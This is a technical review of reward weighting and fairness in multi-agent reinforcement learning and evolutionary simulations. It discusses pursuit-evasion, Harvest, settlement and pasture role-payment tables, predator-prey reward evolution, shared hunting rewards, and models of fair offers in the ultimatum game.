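Training agents on their total reward can produce specialists even when no agent can gain by acting selfishly. In the doctoral thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained three pursuers to catch an evader. The relevant chapter builds on *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2021). A capture adds 50 points to the reward, and each step without one subtracts 0.1. Under individual reward, only a pursuer that makes the capture receives the 50 points. Under mutual reward, every pursuer learns from the sum of all three pursuers' rewards, which is equivalent to giving them egalitarian weights.

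When the pursuers were no faster than the evader, a straight chase no longer worked. Individually rewarded teams then did badly, but mutually rewarded teams kept their performance even at half the evader's speed by dividing the work. Two pursuers herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. Training determined which pursuer took that role.

Grupen measures fairness by how much you can learn about an agent's reward from its identity. This measure, called mutual information, is zero if every pursuer has the same chance of each reward, even if their rewards differ in a single chase. Taking the minimum reward after each chase would be less useful here, because whenever one pursuer makes the capture alone, the other two get no capture reward, no matter which pursuer made it.

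The strictest remedy gives all three pursuers the same policy parameters. This makes the team's behaviour equivariant, meaning that if two pursuers swap places, their actions swap too. Grupen proves that each pursuer's reward is then independent of its identity, provided the pursuers are alike in everything that affects performance and their starting positions are interchangeable. Sharing parameters spread captures evenly, but the pursuers succeeded far less often once their speed dropped below 0.9 of the evader's, because they could not take on fixed roles.

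A softer remedy, equivariance regularisation, lets pursuers keep separate policies but penalises them for choosing different headings in the same situation. For each pair, the penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between their headings, so it is 0 if the headings match and 2 if they are opposite. A weight λ sets how much this penalty counts against reward.

With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, teams maintained their success rate at speeds as low as about 0.7 by giving up a little fairness. With λ at 1, they did worse than teams with identical policies. Across all the settings, fairness reduced success little or not at all at speeds above about 0.8, but reduced it more and more as speed fell below that. At the lowest speeds, some teams looked fair on this measure only because nobody caught anything.

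Equivariance, like rewarding a group by its worst-off member, can make the group more equal without changing which agents transfer reward to which others. But it acts on the agents' behaviour rather than their reward, and it assumes that they have equal abilities.

### When agents differ in what they can earn

If agents differ in ability, equal raw rewards may be a poor target. Suppose one agent can never collect more than one apple and cannot receive gifts. The group's minimum reward then never rises above 1, so the other agents learn nothing from it about how to use their time. If gifts are possible, the same rule may lead the others to work for the weak agent permanently. Whether that is fair depends on whether the group owes that agent compensation for its disadvantage.

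*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how raw equality can also reward selfishness. In its example, two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect, and the second has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The table gives the prisoners' rewards as negative years in prison, and the rescaled rewards that the paper recommends. The paper doesn't consider rewarding a group by its lowest reward, but its example shows what that would do.

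| Choices | Rewards | Minimum | Rescaled rewards | Rescaled minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (−1, −6) | −6 | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| Only the first cooperates | (−3, −5) | −5 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Only the second cooperates | (0, −8) | −8 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both defect | (−2, −7) | −7 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 |

The lower of the two raw rewards is highest when the second prisoner defects against a cooperative partner. The gap between their sentences is also smallest in that outcome, at two years, compared with five when both cooperate. Rewarding the pair by its minimum or penalizing inequality would therefore encourage the second prisoner to defect, although the pair would serve eight years in total instead of seven. Rescaling each prisoner's rewards to run from 0 to 1 makes mutual cooperation the best outcome under either rule.

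Demir and colleagues found similar problems in learning agents. In their version of Harvest, five agents received 0.5 points per apple and five received 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind, received heavy penalties, and stopped moving, leaving the apples to the high-reward agents. With a social value orientation of 45°, which favours equal rewards, the low-reward agents learned to remove high-reward agents from play. Both types fired their beams about equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting them to narrow the gap in rewards.

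They make three changes to these social rewards:

- **Own range:** each agent's fading total of recent rewards is rescaled between the lowest and highest values it has reached so far, and agents compare these rescaled totals.
- **Individual weights:** each agent has its own multiplier on the social part of its reward, so that agents with more influence over the environment can have a stronger social incentive.
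- **Local information:** agents read the rescaled totals only of agents they can see, and pass on what they know about the rest.

With all three changes, both types in Harvest cooperated more actively, and the low-reward agents no longer singled out the others. In the game Coins, an agent earns a point by taking a coin of the other agent's colour, but the other agent loses more than that. When the two agents received different rewards per coin, inequity aversion produced only partial cooperation, whereas the revised version led both to collect only their own coins. Demir and colleagues tested the three changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

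The new target permits large differences in income. If each of the ten Harvest agents picks 100 apples, five receive 50 points each and five receive 150. Each type may be equally close to its own best result, but the equality score for their raw rewards is 0.75. Demir and colleagues accept this because they want the comparison to reflect how cooperatively agents behave rather than how much they earn per apple.

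The rescaling seems riskier in a group that already has a hierarchy. An agent whose running total has never exceeded 2 gets the top score when it reaches 2, just as an agent whose best is 20 does when it reaches 20. A servant that has always been poor could therefore appear as well off as its master. The method works best if an agent's past range reflects its abilities, but the range may also reflect how others have treated it.

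The appendix to *Fairness over Equality* lists individual reward multipliers, set by hand for each game. For inequity aversion in Harvest, they are 4 for low-reward agents and 6 for high-reward agents. Demir and colleagues suggest learning them automatically in future. An evolutionary search could do this, but its designers would have to decide whether the fitness score requires low earners to catch up or only to do well within their own range.

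### Learning from a minimum

Even where the minimum is the right target, it can be hard to learn from. Suppose the richest agent in the (9, 1, 1, 1) group gives away one apple at a time. The harvest becomes (8, 2, 1, 1), then (7, 2, 2, 1), and the minimum is still 1. Only the third gift, which makes it (6, 2, 2, 2), raises the score. A learner that tries one gift sees no benefit and may stop.

Another problem is that an extra apple raises the minimum only when the agent who gets it happens to be alone in last place. If each of four agents is equally likely to be in that position, an extra apple for a particular agent raises the minimum by up to one point in a quarter of cases and has no effect on it in the rest. The same apple always raises the mean by a quarter of a point, so its average effect on the minimum is at most the same. With 100 agents, it would raise the minimum in only one case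 in a hundred.

Clonal groups partly avoid this problem. A useful mutation in a clone improves all four agents, including the poorest, so the group's score is likely to rise. In a mixed group, the same mutation may not raise the score if an unrelated partner does badly. This could explain why the minimum worked best with clones in Schossau and colleagues' genetic algorithm. Central control has a similar advantage in learning, since a single policy learns from the effect of all four moves. But separate learners also did worse than central control under the mean and the maximum, so the minimum isn't the only rule that causes them difficulty.

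*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) also describes any team reward as noisy for agents that learn separately, because they cannot tell how their own actions contributed to it. In its tests, where agents could observe everything, replacing individual rewards with a team reward did not hurt performance. This is mildly reassuring about shared rewards, but the tests did not use the worst-off member's reward as the team reward.

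A theoretical result suggests that learning to maximise the lowest welfare in a group isn't inherently harder when the group is larger. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an upper bound on the reward lost while learning such a policy, and this bound does not grow with the number of agents, unlike its bound for Nash welfare. However, the method plans one policy for everyone, so it avoids the problem that separate learners face.

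The score also depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over episodes. If four agents take turns across episodes, with one collecting all 12 apples each time, the minimum is 0 in every episode, but each agent averages 3. Schossau and colleagues score the poorest agent in a single episode, which gives turn-taking no credit. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) uses each agent's expected return instead, so its method can credit turn-taking.

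Their method shifts gradually from maximizing the group's total return to maximizing its lowest individual return as a parameter α rises from 0. Each policy update weights an agent's gains in inverse proportion to its expected return raised to the power α (after adding a small constant). If two agents have expected returns of 9 and 1, the poorer agent's gains count about nine times as much at α = 1 and about 81 times as much at α = 2. In Cleanup and a version of Harvest, the method produced fairer outcomes and higher totals than the same kind of learning aimed only at the total. With a high α, each update depends mostly on the gains of the poorest agents, so errors in estimating those gains could make learning less stable.

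Agents can also keep their individual rewards and receive a smaller signal based on the lowest well-being in the group. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, take this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for giving priority to those who benefit least. Their four agents gather berries and can throw them to one another. In one setting, tall agents reach berries in trees and short agents find those on the ground. In the other, the agents have plots with different yields. An agent gains 0.4 points when its action raises the lowest well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't.

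These groups had higher total welfare and more equality than groups without the extra signal, and their poorest members were better off, even though the comparison groups also received rewards for cooperating. The signal arrives at every step, which should make it easier to learn from than a single score at the end. It still provides no reward for the first two gifts in the (9, 1, 1, 1) example, because neither raises the minimum.

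A score that counts every agent but gives poorer ones more weight would reward each gift. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses such a score, assigning weights that decrease from the poorest agent to the richest. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the harvest (9, 1, 1, 1) scores 1.8. The three gifts raise the score to 1.9, 2.1 and 2.4, and an equal division scores 3. The score equals the minimum if the poorest agent gets all the weight, and the mean if all agents are weighted equally. Schossau and colleagues propose testing other intermediate scores, such as the harmonic mean, and leave open whether the minimum would still work in a group that includes selfish agents.

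## How the environment changes which weights evolve

Even when a search scores reward weights by a group's total success, the division of food it favours depends on how many offspring an agent produces from a given amount of food. In a hypothetical example, three agents divide 6 units of food, and the search copies their weights in proportion to their total number of offspring.

| Offspring per agent | Food (2, 2, 2) | Food (3, 3, 0) | Food (6, 0, 0) |
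|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of its food | 4.24 | 3.46 | 2.45 |
| Equal to its food | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Square of its food | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| One if it has at least 5 units | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One if it has at least 3 units | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If offspring increase with the square root of food, each extra unit adds fewer offspring than the last, so food adds the most when it goes to the agent with the least, and equal shares produce the most offspring. If offspring increase with the square of food, each extra unit adds more than the last, and the group has three times as many offspring when one agent eats everything as when all three share equally. If an agent needs 5 units to breed, only a group that concentrates its food has any offspring. If it needs 3, the best division feeds two agents equally and leaves the third with nothing. Evolutionary models of leadership similarly depend on how much surplus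 a group can produce and who controls it.

A search that changes weights in small steps will find some of these divisions more easily than others. If the shares start equal, moving one unit from one agent to another raises the total from 12 to 14 under the square and lowers it from 4.24 to 4.15 under the square root, so the change in the total can guide the search in both cases. When breeding takes 5 units, the total stays at zero until one agent has gained three units, so it can't guide the search before then.

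Thresholds of this kind appear in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation. Predators need 240 to 260 units of energy to reproduce and gain 6 to 10 from each kill, so 240 units take at least 24 kills. Prey need 20 to 30 units to reproduce and are likely to die with less than about 15. The agents cannot share food, but if they could, an even split might keep every prey alive without letting any breed. The best way to divide food for survival can therefore differ from the best way to divide it for reproduction, even in the same environment.

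A weight matrix applied as a weighted sum of rewards can concentrate food in one agent more reliably than it can produce equal shares. Collapsed authoritarian weights lead the group towards (6, 0, 0), but egalitarian weights leave agents indifferent to how they divide the food. In the square-root environment, a search would therefore need something else to produce equal shares, such as a product of rewards or self-interested agents that happen to be equally good at finding food.

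The best division for the group may also differ from the one that selection on individuals favours. Suppose the weights belong to individuals, each agent starts with 2 units of food, and an agent's number of offspring is the square of its food. An agent that gives all its food away has no offspring instead of 4, while the recipient has 16 instead of 4. If the two are unrelated, the giver's weights disappear after one generation, however well the group does.

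Selection can still favour the gift between relatives. By Hamilton's rule, it does so when relatedness is above one third, because the giver loses 4 offspring and the recipient gains 12. A second giver also loses 4 but adds 20 to the same recipient, so relatedness only has to exceed one fifth. If the number of offspring is the square root of resources, the giver loses 1.41 offspring and the recipient gains 0.59, so individual selection opposes the gift even between clones. When breeding takes 5 units, an agent with 2 units cannot breed and loses no offspring by giving them away. Selection then favours two such agents giving everything to a third at any positive relatedness.

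### Why one-way weights need recognisable agents

A search can favour one-way weights only if they can be tied to something that stays the same between episodes, such as an agent's position. Under authoritarian weights for three agents, care received minus care given is −1, −1 and 2. If the program shuffles the agents before every episode, each agent is at the top a third of the time, and the average for each is zero. The search then cannot favour any particular agent, and the agents have no time to learn whom to serve.

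During its life, an agent must be able to tell whose reward it is working for. Between generations, the search must assign each row of the matrix to the same individual, or at least to the same kind of individual. A fixed name, a visible trait, a position in a network, or a job would meet both requirements. Weights tied to jobs are much easier to search, because a complete matrix for a hundred agents has 10,000 entries, while one for four jobs has 16.

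Searches of arXiv found no experiment that evolves a complete agent-to-agent weight matrix across several environments, although one may have appeared elsewhere. Wang and colleagues evolved different weights in Cleanup and Harvest, but those weights did not stay with particular agents from one episode to the next.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* comes closest in form, but genetic similarity fixes the weight for each pair of agents, so the environment can affect only what the weight multiplies. Rosseau and colleagues define several rewards based on births and deaths for the open-ended world they propose, and the choice of reward matters a good deal.

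Suppose agents A and B both have the genotype 1111, and agent C has 1110. Under the longevity reward, A receives 1 point per step as long as any copy of its own genotype is alive, plus 0.75 for C's genotype, or 1.75 in total. Under the combined reward, A is rewarded for every living agent separately and receives 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75. If B dies, A's longevity reward doesn't change, but its combined reward falls by 1. If C dies instead, A loses 0.75 under either reward.

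A therefore has more reason to save C than to save its own clone when the goal is longevity, but the combined reward puts the clone first. A third version, the replication reward, adds reward for each birth and subtracts it for each death, again weighted by similarity. It equals the change in the combined reward from one step to the next. All three versions use the same similarity weights, so a researcher could not tell from the weights alone which relatives the agents would sacrifice.

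### Evolving payments between roles

In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) evolved a table whose rows and columns stand for roles. A hundred individuals live on a 10-by-10 grid whose edges wrap around, so each has eight neighbours. At every step, each individual chooses a role, receives food that depends on its own role and its neighbours' roles, and then exchanges food with its neighbours according to the table.

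Every individual is selfish. It keeps an estimate of how much food each role brings, usually picks the role with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. After each step, it moves its estimate for the chosen role partway towards the amount of food it ended up with.

The table sets how strongly each role encourages or discourages every other role by giving it food or taking food from it. A positive entry means giving, so if the entry from hunter to cleaner is 0.60, each hunter gives 0.60 units to each cleaner next to it at every step. A negative entry means taking, so an entry of −0.62 from cleaner to hunter lets each cleaner take 0.62 units from each hunter next to it. Both entries move food from hunters to cleaners. Agents can't give or lose food they don't have, and they can't refuse to take part.

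These entries are reward weights on an event, the presence of a neighbour in a certain role. They differ from the entries of W because a hunter gives the same amount to a starving cleaner as to a well-fed one. They also transfer actual food, whereas the weights in W change only what an agent learns from.

The search starts with a random table and repeatedly changes it slightly, by adding noise to the entries, adding a rule or deleting one. After each change, the individuals learn their roles under the new table, which replaces the old one if the group's score improves. Yaman and colleagues call this cultural evolution and interpret it as selection between groups, although they simulate only one group at a time.

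In the published version, *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (2023), the score is the average food per individual minus a penalty for every rule in the table. With a penalty of 0.2 per rule, an eight-rule table loses 1.6 points, which is a lot when the average can reach at most 6. Yaman and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that people pass on simple norms more easily than complicated ones.

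Exchanges neither create nor destroy food, so they can raise the group's average only by leading someone to choose a more useful role.

### What a settlement pays its cleaners and soldiers

In the first of two games, settlement maintenance, individuals can be foragers, hunters, cleaners or soldiers. Foragers can feed themselves without help. Hunting brings in more food, but only works if at least five individuals in a neighbourhood hunt at the same time. When everyone hunts, each hunter gets 6 units. Cleaners and soldiers get no food of their own.

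Waste builds up to a limit, and each individual loses food equal to the amount of waste in its cell. A cleaner stops waste from building up around it. Attackers strike each cell with a certain probability and steal everything the occupant has just gathered, unless a soldier is next to the occupant. Yaman and colleagues used five environments with different waste limits and attack probabilities, and ran the search 30 times in each.

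Selfish individuals without exchanges all became foragers, in part because a lone hunter gains little and so rarely discovers that hunting can be worthwhile. With evolved tables, individuals took up whichever roles their environment required. The transfers below come from the examples that Yaman and colleagues publish for a penalty of 0.2. Each is the amount that one neighbour receives from one hunter per step, whether the hunter gives it or the neighbour takes it.

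| Waste limit | Attack probability | Roles that individuals learned | Paid to a cleaner | Paid to a soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Hunter | – | – |
| 6 | 0 | Hunter, cleaner | 0.57–0.64 | – |
| 0 | 1 | Hunter, soldier | – | 0.19–0.34 |
| 3.2 | 0.5 | Hunter, cleaner, soldier | 0.38–0.57 | 0.31–0.42 |

The last row leaves out one unusual table. In a fifth environment, with a waste limit of 6 and constant attacks, individuals also learned all three roles. The tables there had three to five rules.

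Without waste or attacks, every table shrank to a single rule that moved food from foragers to hunters. The amount varied from 0.03 to 2.8, so its exact size hardly mattered. The transfer makes hunting attractive while there are still too few hunters for it to succeed. Once everyone hunts, no foragers are left to give food, so the rule has no further effect and everyone receives 6.

Payments to cleaners never stop, and they fall in a much narrower range. In all ten examples from the environment with waste alone, a hunter gave up between 0.57 and 0.64 units, although six tables used a gift and four used a seizure. These payments lie just below 0.67, where cleaners and hunters earn the same. A cleaner with eight hunters around it collects eight payments, while a hunter next to one cleaner keeps 6 minus one payment. The reason for the narrow range may be that payments above 0.67 would make too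 many individuals want to clean, which would lower the group's average.

Soldiers received about half as much as cleaners, even though their work is worth as much to the group. A hunter loses all 6 units if it is unprotected under constant attack, or if waste reaches its limit. The difference in pay probably comes from what each worker could earn by hunting instead. A cleaner that tries hunting for a step does well at first, because waste takes time to build up, while a soldier that tries it loses its catch at once unless another soldier is nearby. It therefore takes less food to keep a soldier guarding.

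The environment with milder threats is a partial check on this explanation. There, a hunter without protection loses its food only half the time, so quitting should be more tempting for soldiers, and hunters did give them more reward. Hunters gave cleaners less, which the explanation does not predict. Hunters in that environment also have to give up reward for both services, which may have made hunting less attractive to cleaners.

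### How the payments divided the food

Yaman and colleagues report only the average payoff of whole groups, but what each role earned can be roughly estimated from the rules. If one cleaner is surrounded by eight hunters who each pay 0.60, and no waste has built up, the cleaner receives 4.8 units and each hunter keeps 5.4, for an equality score of 0.99. Without payments, the cleaner would get nothing and the score would be 0.89. If eight hunters each pay a soldier 0.27, the soldier receives about 2.2 units and each hunter keeps about 5.7, for a score of 0.93.

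Real groups would be less regular than this because blocks of nine do not fit evenly into a 10-by-10 grid, so some hunters must border two cleaners. These hunters give units to both and keep 4.8, the same as the cleaner in the example.

The estimate suggests a division of labour unlike the one in Cleanup, where full-time cleaners often end up with almost nothing. Agents that care about the others' apples will clean without getting anything in return, but the selfish individuals in the settlement clean only if they earn enough from it, so the group has to feed them. In this environment, selfish learning protects the cleaners better than altruism does, provided a rule forces the others to compensate them.

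It protects them only as far as the environment requires. In one table from the environment with both threats, a cleaner could take 5.29 units from a hunter, a hunter could take 2.73 from a cleaner, and hunters gave soldiers 3.84. A hunter with 6 units has too little for both the cleaner and the soldier, so the outcome depends on who acts first. A score based on average food does not penalise this.

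Individuals can change roles at every step, but they settled into stable roles as they learned. Yaman and colleagues point out that stable roles are enough for lasting social layers to emerge, even though the individuals start out alike and do not inherit wealth. The estimated gap between a soldier and a hunter is an example. But the hierarchy is between roles, and an individual's early experience and place on the grid determine which role it gets.

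Compulsory payment is the weakest part of the design. A hunter that kept its 0.60 units would earn more than its neighbours, so if each individual carried its own rules, selection would favour those that refused to pay. Yaman and colleagues accept this and argue that such norms have to evolve in whole groups. They justify the compulsion by assuming a further norm that requires everyone to enforce the rules, and they support this assumption with laboratory and field studies of people. Their simulation doesn't test whether that further norm could evolve.

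### Rules for a shared pasture

In the second game, common pasture, each individual acts as a greedy herder, a considerate herder or a worker. Herders graze the cells around them, and a cell they strip bare never recovers. Workers gather nothing but can make the grass grow faster. Selfish individuals all became greedy herders and soon destroyed the pasture. The environments differ in how fast the grass grows by itself and how much a worker adds to that growth.

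Where nothing could make the grass grow, no rule helped, and with the penalty in place the tables shrank towards zero rules. In another environment, all ten published tables moved food from greedy to considerate herders, in amounts between 2.5 and 6. The resulting population was mostly considerate herders, with a few greedy ones scattered among them. The heavy tax on greedy herders kept their numbers low enough for the grass to survive.

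In a third environment, both kinds of herder gave food to workers in all four published tables. The environment is labelled as one where workers add nothing to the growth of the grass. Yaman and colleagues explain that an idle worker still occupies a cell where a herder might otherwise graze. If so, the group gives some individuals food for doing nothing, which may be reasonable if their restraint keeps the pasture alive.

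However, Yaman and colleagues may have swapped the two labels. In the environment where greedy herders paid considerate ones, the grass supposedly grows only with the help of workers, yet neither the rules nor the description of the population includes any workers. If the labels were swapped, the payments would make more immediate sense, because workers would be earning food where the grass depends on them to grow.

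The search was also less reliable in this game. With the penalty on rules, only 4 of 30 runs found a table that preserved the pasture in the third environment, and 7 of 30 did so in an environment with moderate growth of both kinds. The penalty probably removed useful rules before the search found the other rules they depended on. A search can therefore fail to produce fair or productive weights even where they exist.

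### Altruists and fast learners

Yaman and colleagues also tested individuals that did not exchange food and whose level of care for their neighbours was set by hand. Altruists learned only from their neighbours' average payoff, and half-altruists gave equal weight to that average and to their own payoff. With eight neighbours, a half-altruist puts a weight of 0.5 on its own payoff and 0.0625 on each neighbour's. Two neighbours of the same type give each other equal weight, so neither ranks above the other.

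Both kinds of altruist did better than selfish individuals without evolved payments but worse than those with them. Selfish individuals with evolved payments came closest to the upper bound, which Yaman and colleagues obtained by evolving a fixed role for every cell.

The way these individuals learn may put altruists at a disadvantage. Each estimate depends only on the payoff in the step when an individual holds a role, but cleaning helps gradually, by keeping waste from building up. An altruist that cleans for one step therefore sees little improvement in its neighbours' food, while a paid cleaner gets its reward in the same step. Learners that plan for future rewards, like the agents in Cleanup, might narrow the gap. The comparison is also uneven because the search tuned the payments to each environment, while the altruists had the same weights everywhere.

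Evolved reward weights suit a particular kind of learner as well as a particular environment. The main tables of weights evolved with individuals that moved their estimates by a tenth of the difference after each step. When Yaman and colleagues reduced this to a hundredth, the same tables usually worked about as well but more slowly. When they raised it to a half, the tables often did worse, perhaps because individuals settled on a role too early. Tables that evolved with the faster or slower learners did about as well as the originals. Weights that produce a good division of labour in one population could therefore fail in another population in the same environment that learns at a different speed.

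### Company under predators and hunger

The weights in the settlement evolved through selection on groups. Kanagawa and Doya's prey and predators show how the environment affects weights under individual selection. Each animal's reward at each step is

r = w_eat × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (movement) + 0.1 × w_prey × (closeness of the nearest prey) + 0.1 × w_pred × (closeness of the nearest predator)

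Movement and closeness both run from 0 to 1. With all weights at 10, eating one item gives 10 points and touching another prey gives 1 point per step. The factors of 0.01 and 0.1 compensate for animals often being near others but rarely eating.

The weights w_prey and w_pred reward an animal for being near others, not for sharing with them. Each weight applies to a whole species, so an animal cannot prefer one companion to another. The evolved weights can therefore produce herds or loners, but not animals that serve a particular individual.

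Kanagawa and Doya made the environment harsher in two ways, which had opposite effects on the social weight. When they widened predators' mouths so that they could catch prey from more angles, the prey evolved a stronger dislike of predators and a stronger liking for each other. When they cut the food supply from five items every ten steps to four, more of the prey evolved a dislike of each other. A neighbour offers some protection from predators but also competes for food.

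The second result is harder to interpret, because less food also meant fewer predators. Their average number fell from about 23 to 18, while the number of prey rose from about 349 to 375. Kanagawa and Doya use the fall in predators to explain why scarcity hardly changed the prey's fear. Having fewer predators would also make it less valuable for prey to stay near each other, so hunger may not be the whole reason they were more solitary. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to hold the number of predators constant while reducing food.

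When the food supply rose to six items every ten steps, predators became more common, prey became slightly rarer, and, surprisingly, most prey evolved a positive weight on seeing predators. This setting was also very unstable. Kanagawa and Doya needed 13 runs to get the five they report, and they left out runs that ended in extinction. The reported weights therefore come only from populations that survived, and they may differ from those an average population would evolve.

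The same caution applies to the predators with the largest mouths, which evolved a negative weight on eating in most of the five reported runs, as if feeding were unpleasant. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint keeps predators from destroying their own food supply. In the one run they left out, predators evolved strong weights on eating and seeing prey, the prey population collapsed, and the predators died out after about two million steps.

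Individual selection doesn't usually favour such restraint, because prey that one predator spares can feed its rivals. Leaving out the extinct population may have made restraint look more common than it is. Predators with very wide mouths may also catch enough prey by bumping into them, and so gain little from an appetite. The published results don't rule out either possibility.

### Herds and loners in one population

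Different weights can also succeed side by side in the same environment. In the run where the prey split into a grouping lineage and a solitary one, both lineages lasted for millions of steps, and both kinds of prey were still being born after nine million. But the solitary prey began to outnumber the grouping prey between eight and nine million steps. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that the solitary lineage eventually replaced the other, so their coexistence may have been a slow takeover.

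Other runs produced a similar mixture of weights, but the majority differed. Prey that disliked predators dominated three of the five runs in the default environment. In the other two, most prey had positive weights on both predators and other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that staying near others protected these prey so well that they no longer needed to fear predators individually. They also propose that a strategy can do well because few others use it. If so, an environment favours a mixture of weights rather than a single value.

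In the two runs where most prey were drawn to predators, the predators' own weight on seeing prey stayed near zero, perhaps because their food came to them. This one-way attraction follows the roles of the two species and resembles a hierarchical weight in form. The prey that approached a predator also sometimes ended up feeding it. The resemblance is limited, though, because the prey gained nothing from a predator's success.

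In the version with pitfalls instead of predators, the animals evolved a positive weight on seeing pits in all five runs that Kanagawa and Doya report, even though touching a pit drained 10 units of energy. Food had accumulated around the pits, probably because animals ate everything elsewhere, and a well-fed animal could survive a few falls. The animals had evolved to look for food where it happened to be left, but someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that they enjoyed danger.

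### Shared and individual rewards in hunting

Zhao and colleagues found in *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022) that hunters rewarded individually did better than hunters that shared rewards, even though sharing seems natural when several hunters contribute to a kill that only one of them may complete. The advantage of individual rewards was greatest when hunts were difficult, groups were large and actions were heavily penalized.

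Free-riding could produce all of these trends if hunters divide the reward for each catch. Suppose a catch is worth 10 points, and a hunter that joins the chase loses 0.5 points but raises the chance of a catch by 20 percentage points. If it keeps the whole catch, joining brings in 2 points on average, for a net gain of 1.5. If three hunters share the catch equally, it gains only 0.17 by joining, and if five share it, it loses 0.1. In a harder hunt, where joining raises the chance of a catch by only 10 percentage points, a hunter already loses by joining in a group of three. A larger penalty for chasing also makes joining a loss in smaller groups.

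Grupen's thesis suggests the opposite, since shared rewards worked better there once the pursuers were no faster than the evader. Part of the difference may come from the size of the shared reward. Each of Grupen's pursuers was rewarded with the full value of a capture, so an extra pursuer didn't dilute anyone's incentive. There were also only three pursuers. A weight of 1 on every partner's catch and a weight of one third on every catch both treat partners equally, but the first gives a hunter a much stronger incentive to chase.

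*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) also found that sharing matters. Whether predators learned to hunt together depended both on how often they succeeded alone and on whether they shared the reward after a capture. Larger groups succeeded more often and took less time. This result does not directly contradict Zhao and colleagues, because predators can catch prey often without working together, and working together does not always help them catch more.

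These three experiments fixed the reward weights in advance. If a search scored weights by a group's total catch, it would probably keep shared weights for Grupen's fast evaders and drop them in the large, energy-intensive hunts that Zhao and colleagues studied. Selection on individual catches would also favor hunters that let their partners do the chasing, because they save energy whichever reward the group learns from.

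The collaborative hunters usually kept the same roles, but they could also swap. A hunter that drives prey towards a partner depends on that partner to share the kill, unless it sometimes makes the capture and is rewarded directly. If hunters swapped roles often enough, their individual rewards could be roughly equal over many hunts, even without sharing.

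## The evolution of equal and unequal splits in bargaining

Bargaining games leave out the hunting and cleaning, so two players only have to agree on how to divide a fixed sum. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers the responder a share. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum that way, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In the demand game, both players name the share they want at the same time. Each gets its demand if the two demands add up to no more than the sum, and otherwise both get nothing.

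In a single ultimatum game, a selfish responder should accept any positive offer, because something is better than nothing. A selfish proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible. But Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, cite experiments in which human proposers typically offered 40–50% of the sum and responders often refused offers below 20%. Offers also vary across cultures. Krakovská and Hanel (2025), in *More Than Opinions*, cite a study of 15 small-scale societies in which the Quichua made greedy offers and the Lamalera often offered more than half.

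Fixed reward weights explain this behaviour poorly. If a responder is offered 20 points out of 100, refusing is worth zero to it and accepting is worth 20 + 80w, where w is its weight on the proposer's reward. It therefore refuses only if w is below −0.25, and caring about the proposer makes it more willing to accept a bad deal. A proposer with a weight below 1 on the responder's reward keeps as much as it can, and one with a weight above 1 gives away as much as it can, so neither prefers an even split. Inequity aversion can produce both refusals and even splits. In the formula that Hughes and colleagues used, a responder refuses the 20 points if its envy (α) is above one third, and a proposer prefers an even split if its guilt (β) is above one half.

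### Routes to a fair offer

In *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game*, Debove, Baumard and André (2016) reviewed 36 models from 30 years of research and found no consensus among them. They sorted the models into six families, based on alternating roles, reputation, noise, spite, spatial structure and empathy.

Reputation gives responders a selfish reason to refuse low offers. A responder that refuses 20 points loses 20, but it recovers the loss if the next proposer hears about the refusal and offers 40 instead. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) showed in *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* that fairness evolves when proposers can find out which deals a responder has accepted before. As with visible preferences, the willingness to refuse benefits the responder only because it changes what others do.

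Noise models rely on proposers losing more from their mistakes than responders do. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) gives the example of a responder who refuses 1 euro out of 10 but would have accepted 2. The responder loses 1 euro by refusing, while the proposer loses the 8 euros it would have kept by offering 2. Mutation keeps producing demanding responders, and selection removes them slowly because they lose little by refusing low offers, so proposers do better if they offer a little extra to reduce the risk of refusal.

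This effect is fairly small. In a well-known model from 2013, each mutant received a new offer and a new minimum drawn at random from the whole range, so the average mutant asked for half the total, regardless of what its parent had asked for. Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced these jumps with changes of at most ten percentage points. Offers and minimums then stayed low unless selection was very weak. Without selection, both average half because half is the middle of the range. A search for reward weights could mislead researchers in the same way if it redraws weights at random, because the midpoint of the allowed range would look like an evolved preference.

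The noise models also predict that most responders will accept almost any offer and that fewer responders will set each higher minimum. Akdeniz and van Veelen report that laboratory experiments do not show this pattern. This mismatch seems to me a more serious problem for the models than the low averages.

Partner choice works through the option to leave. If a responder can easily find someone who offers half, a selfish responder refuses 20% because it can get more by waiting. *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, by Debove and colleagues, examines the case where strong individuals could coerce weak ones. Krakovská and Hanel summarise this line of work as showing that fair division can evolve despite unequal roles if changing partners is easy. They also describe a model in which offers became very generous when dissatisfied responders could find new partners, but greedy when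 dissatisfied proposers could.

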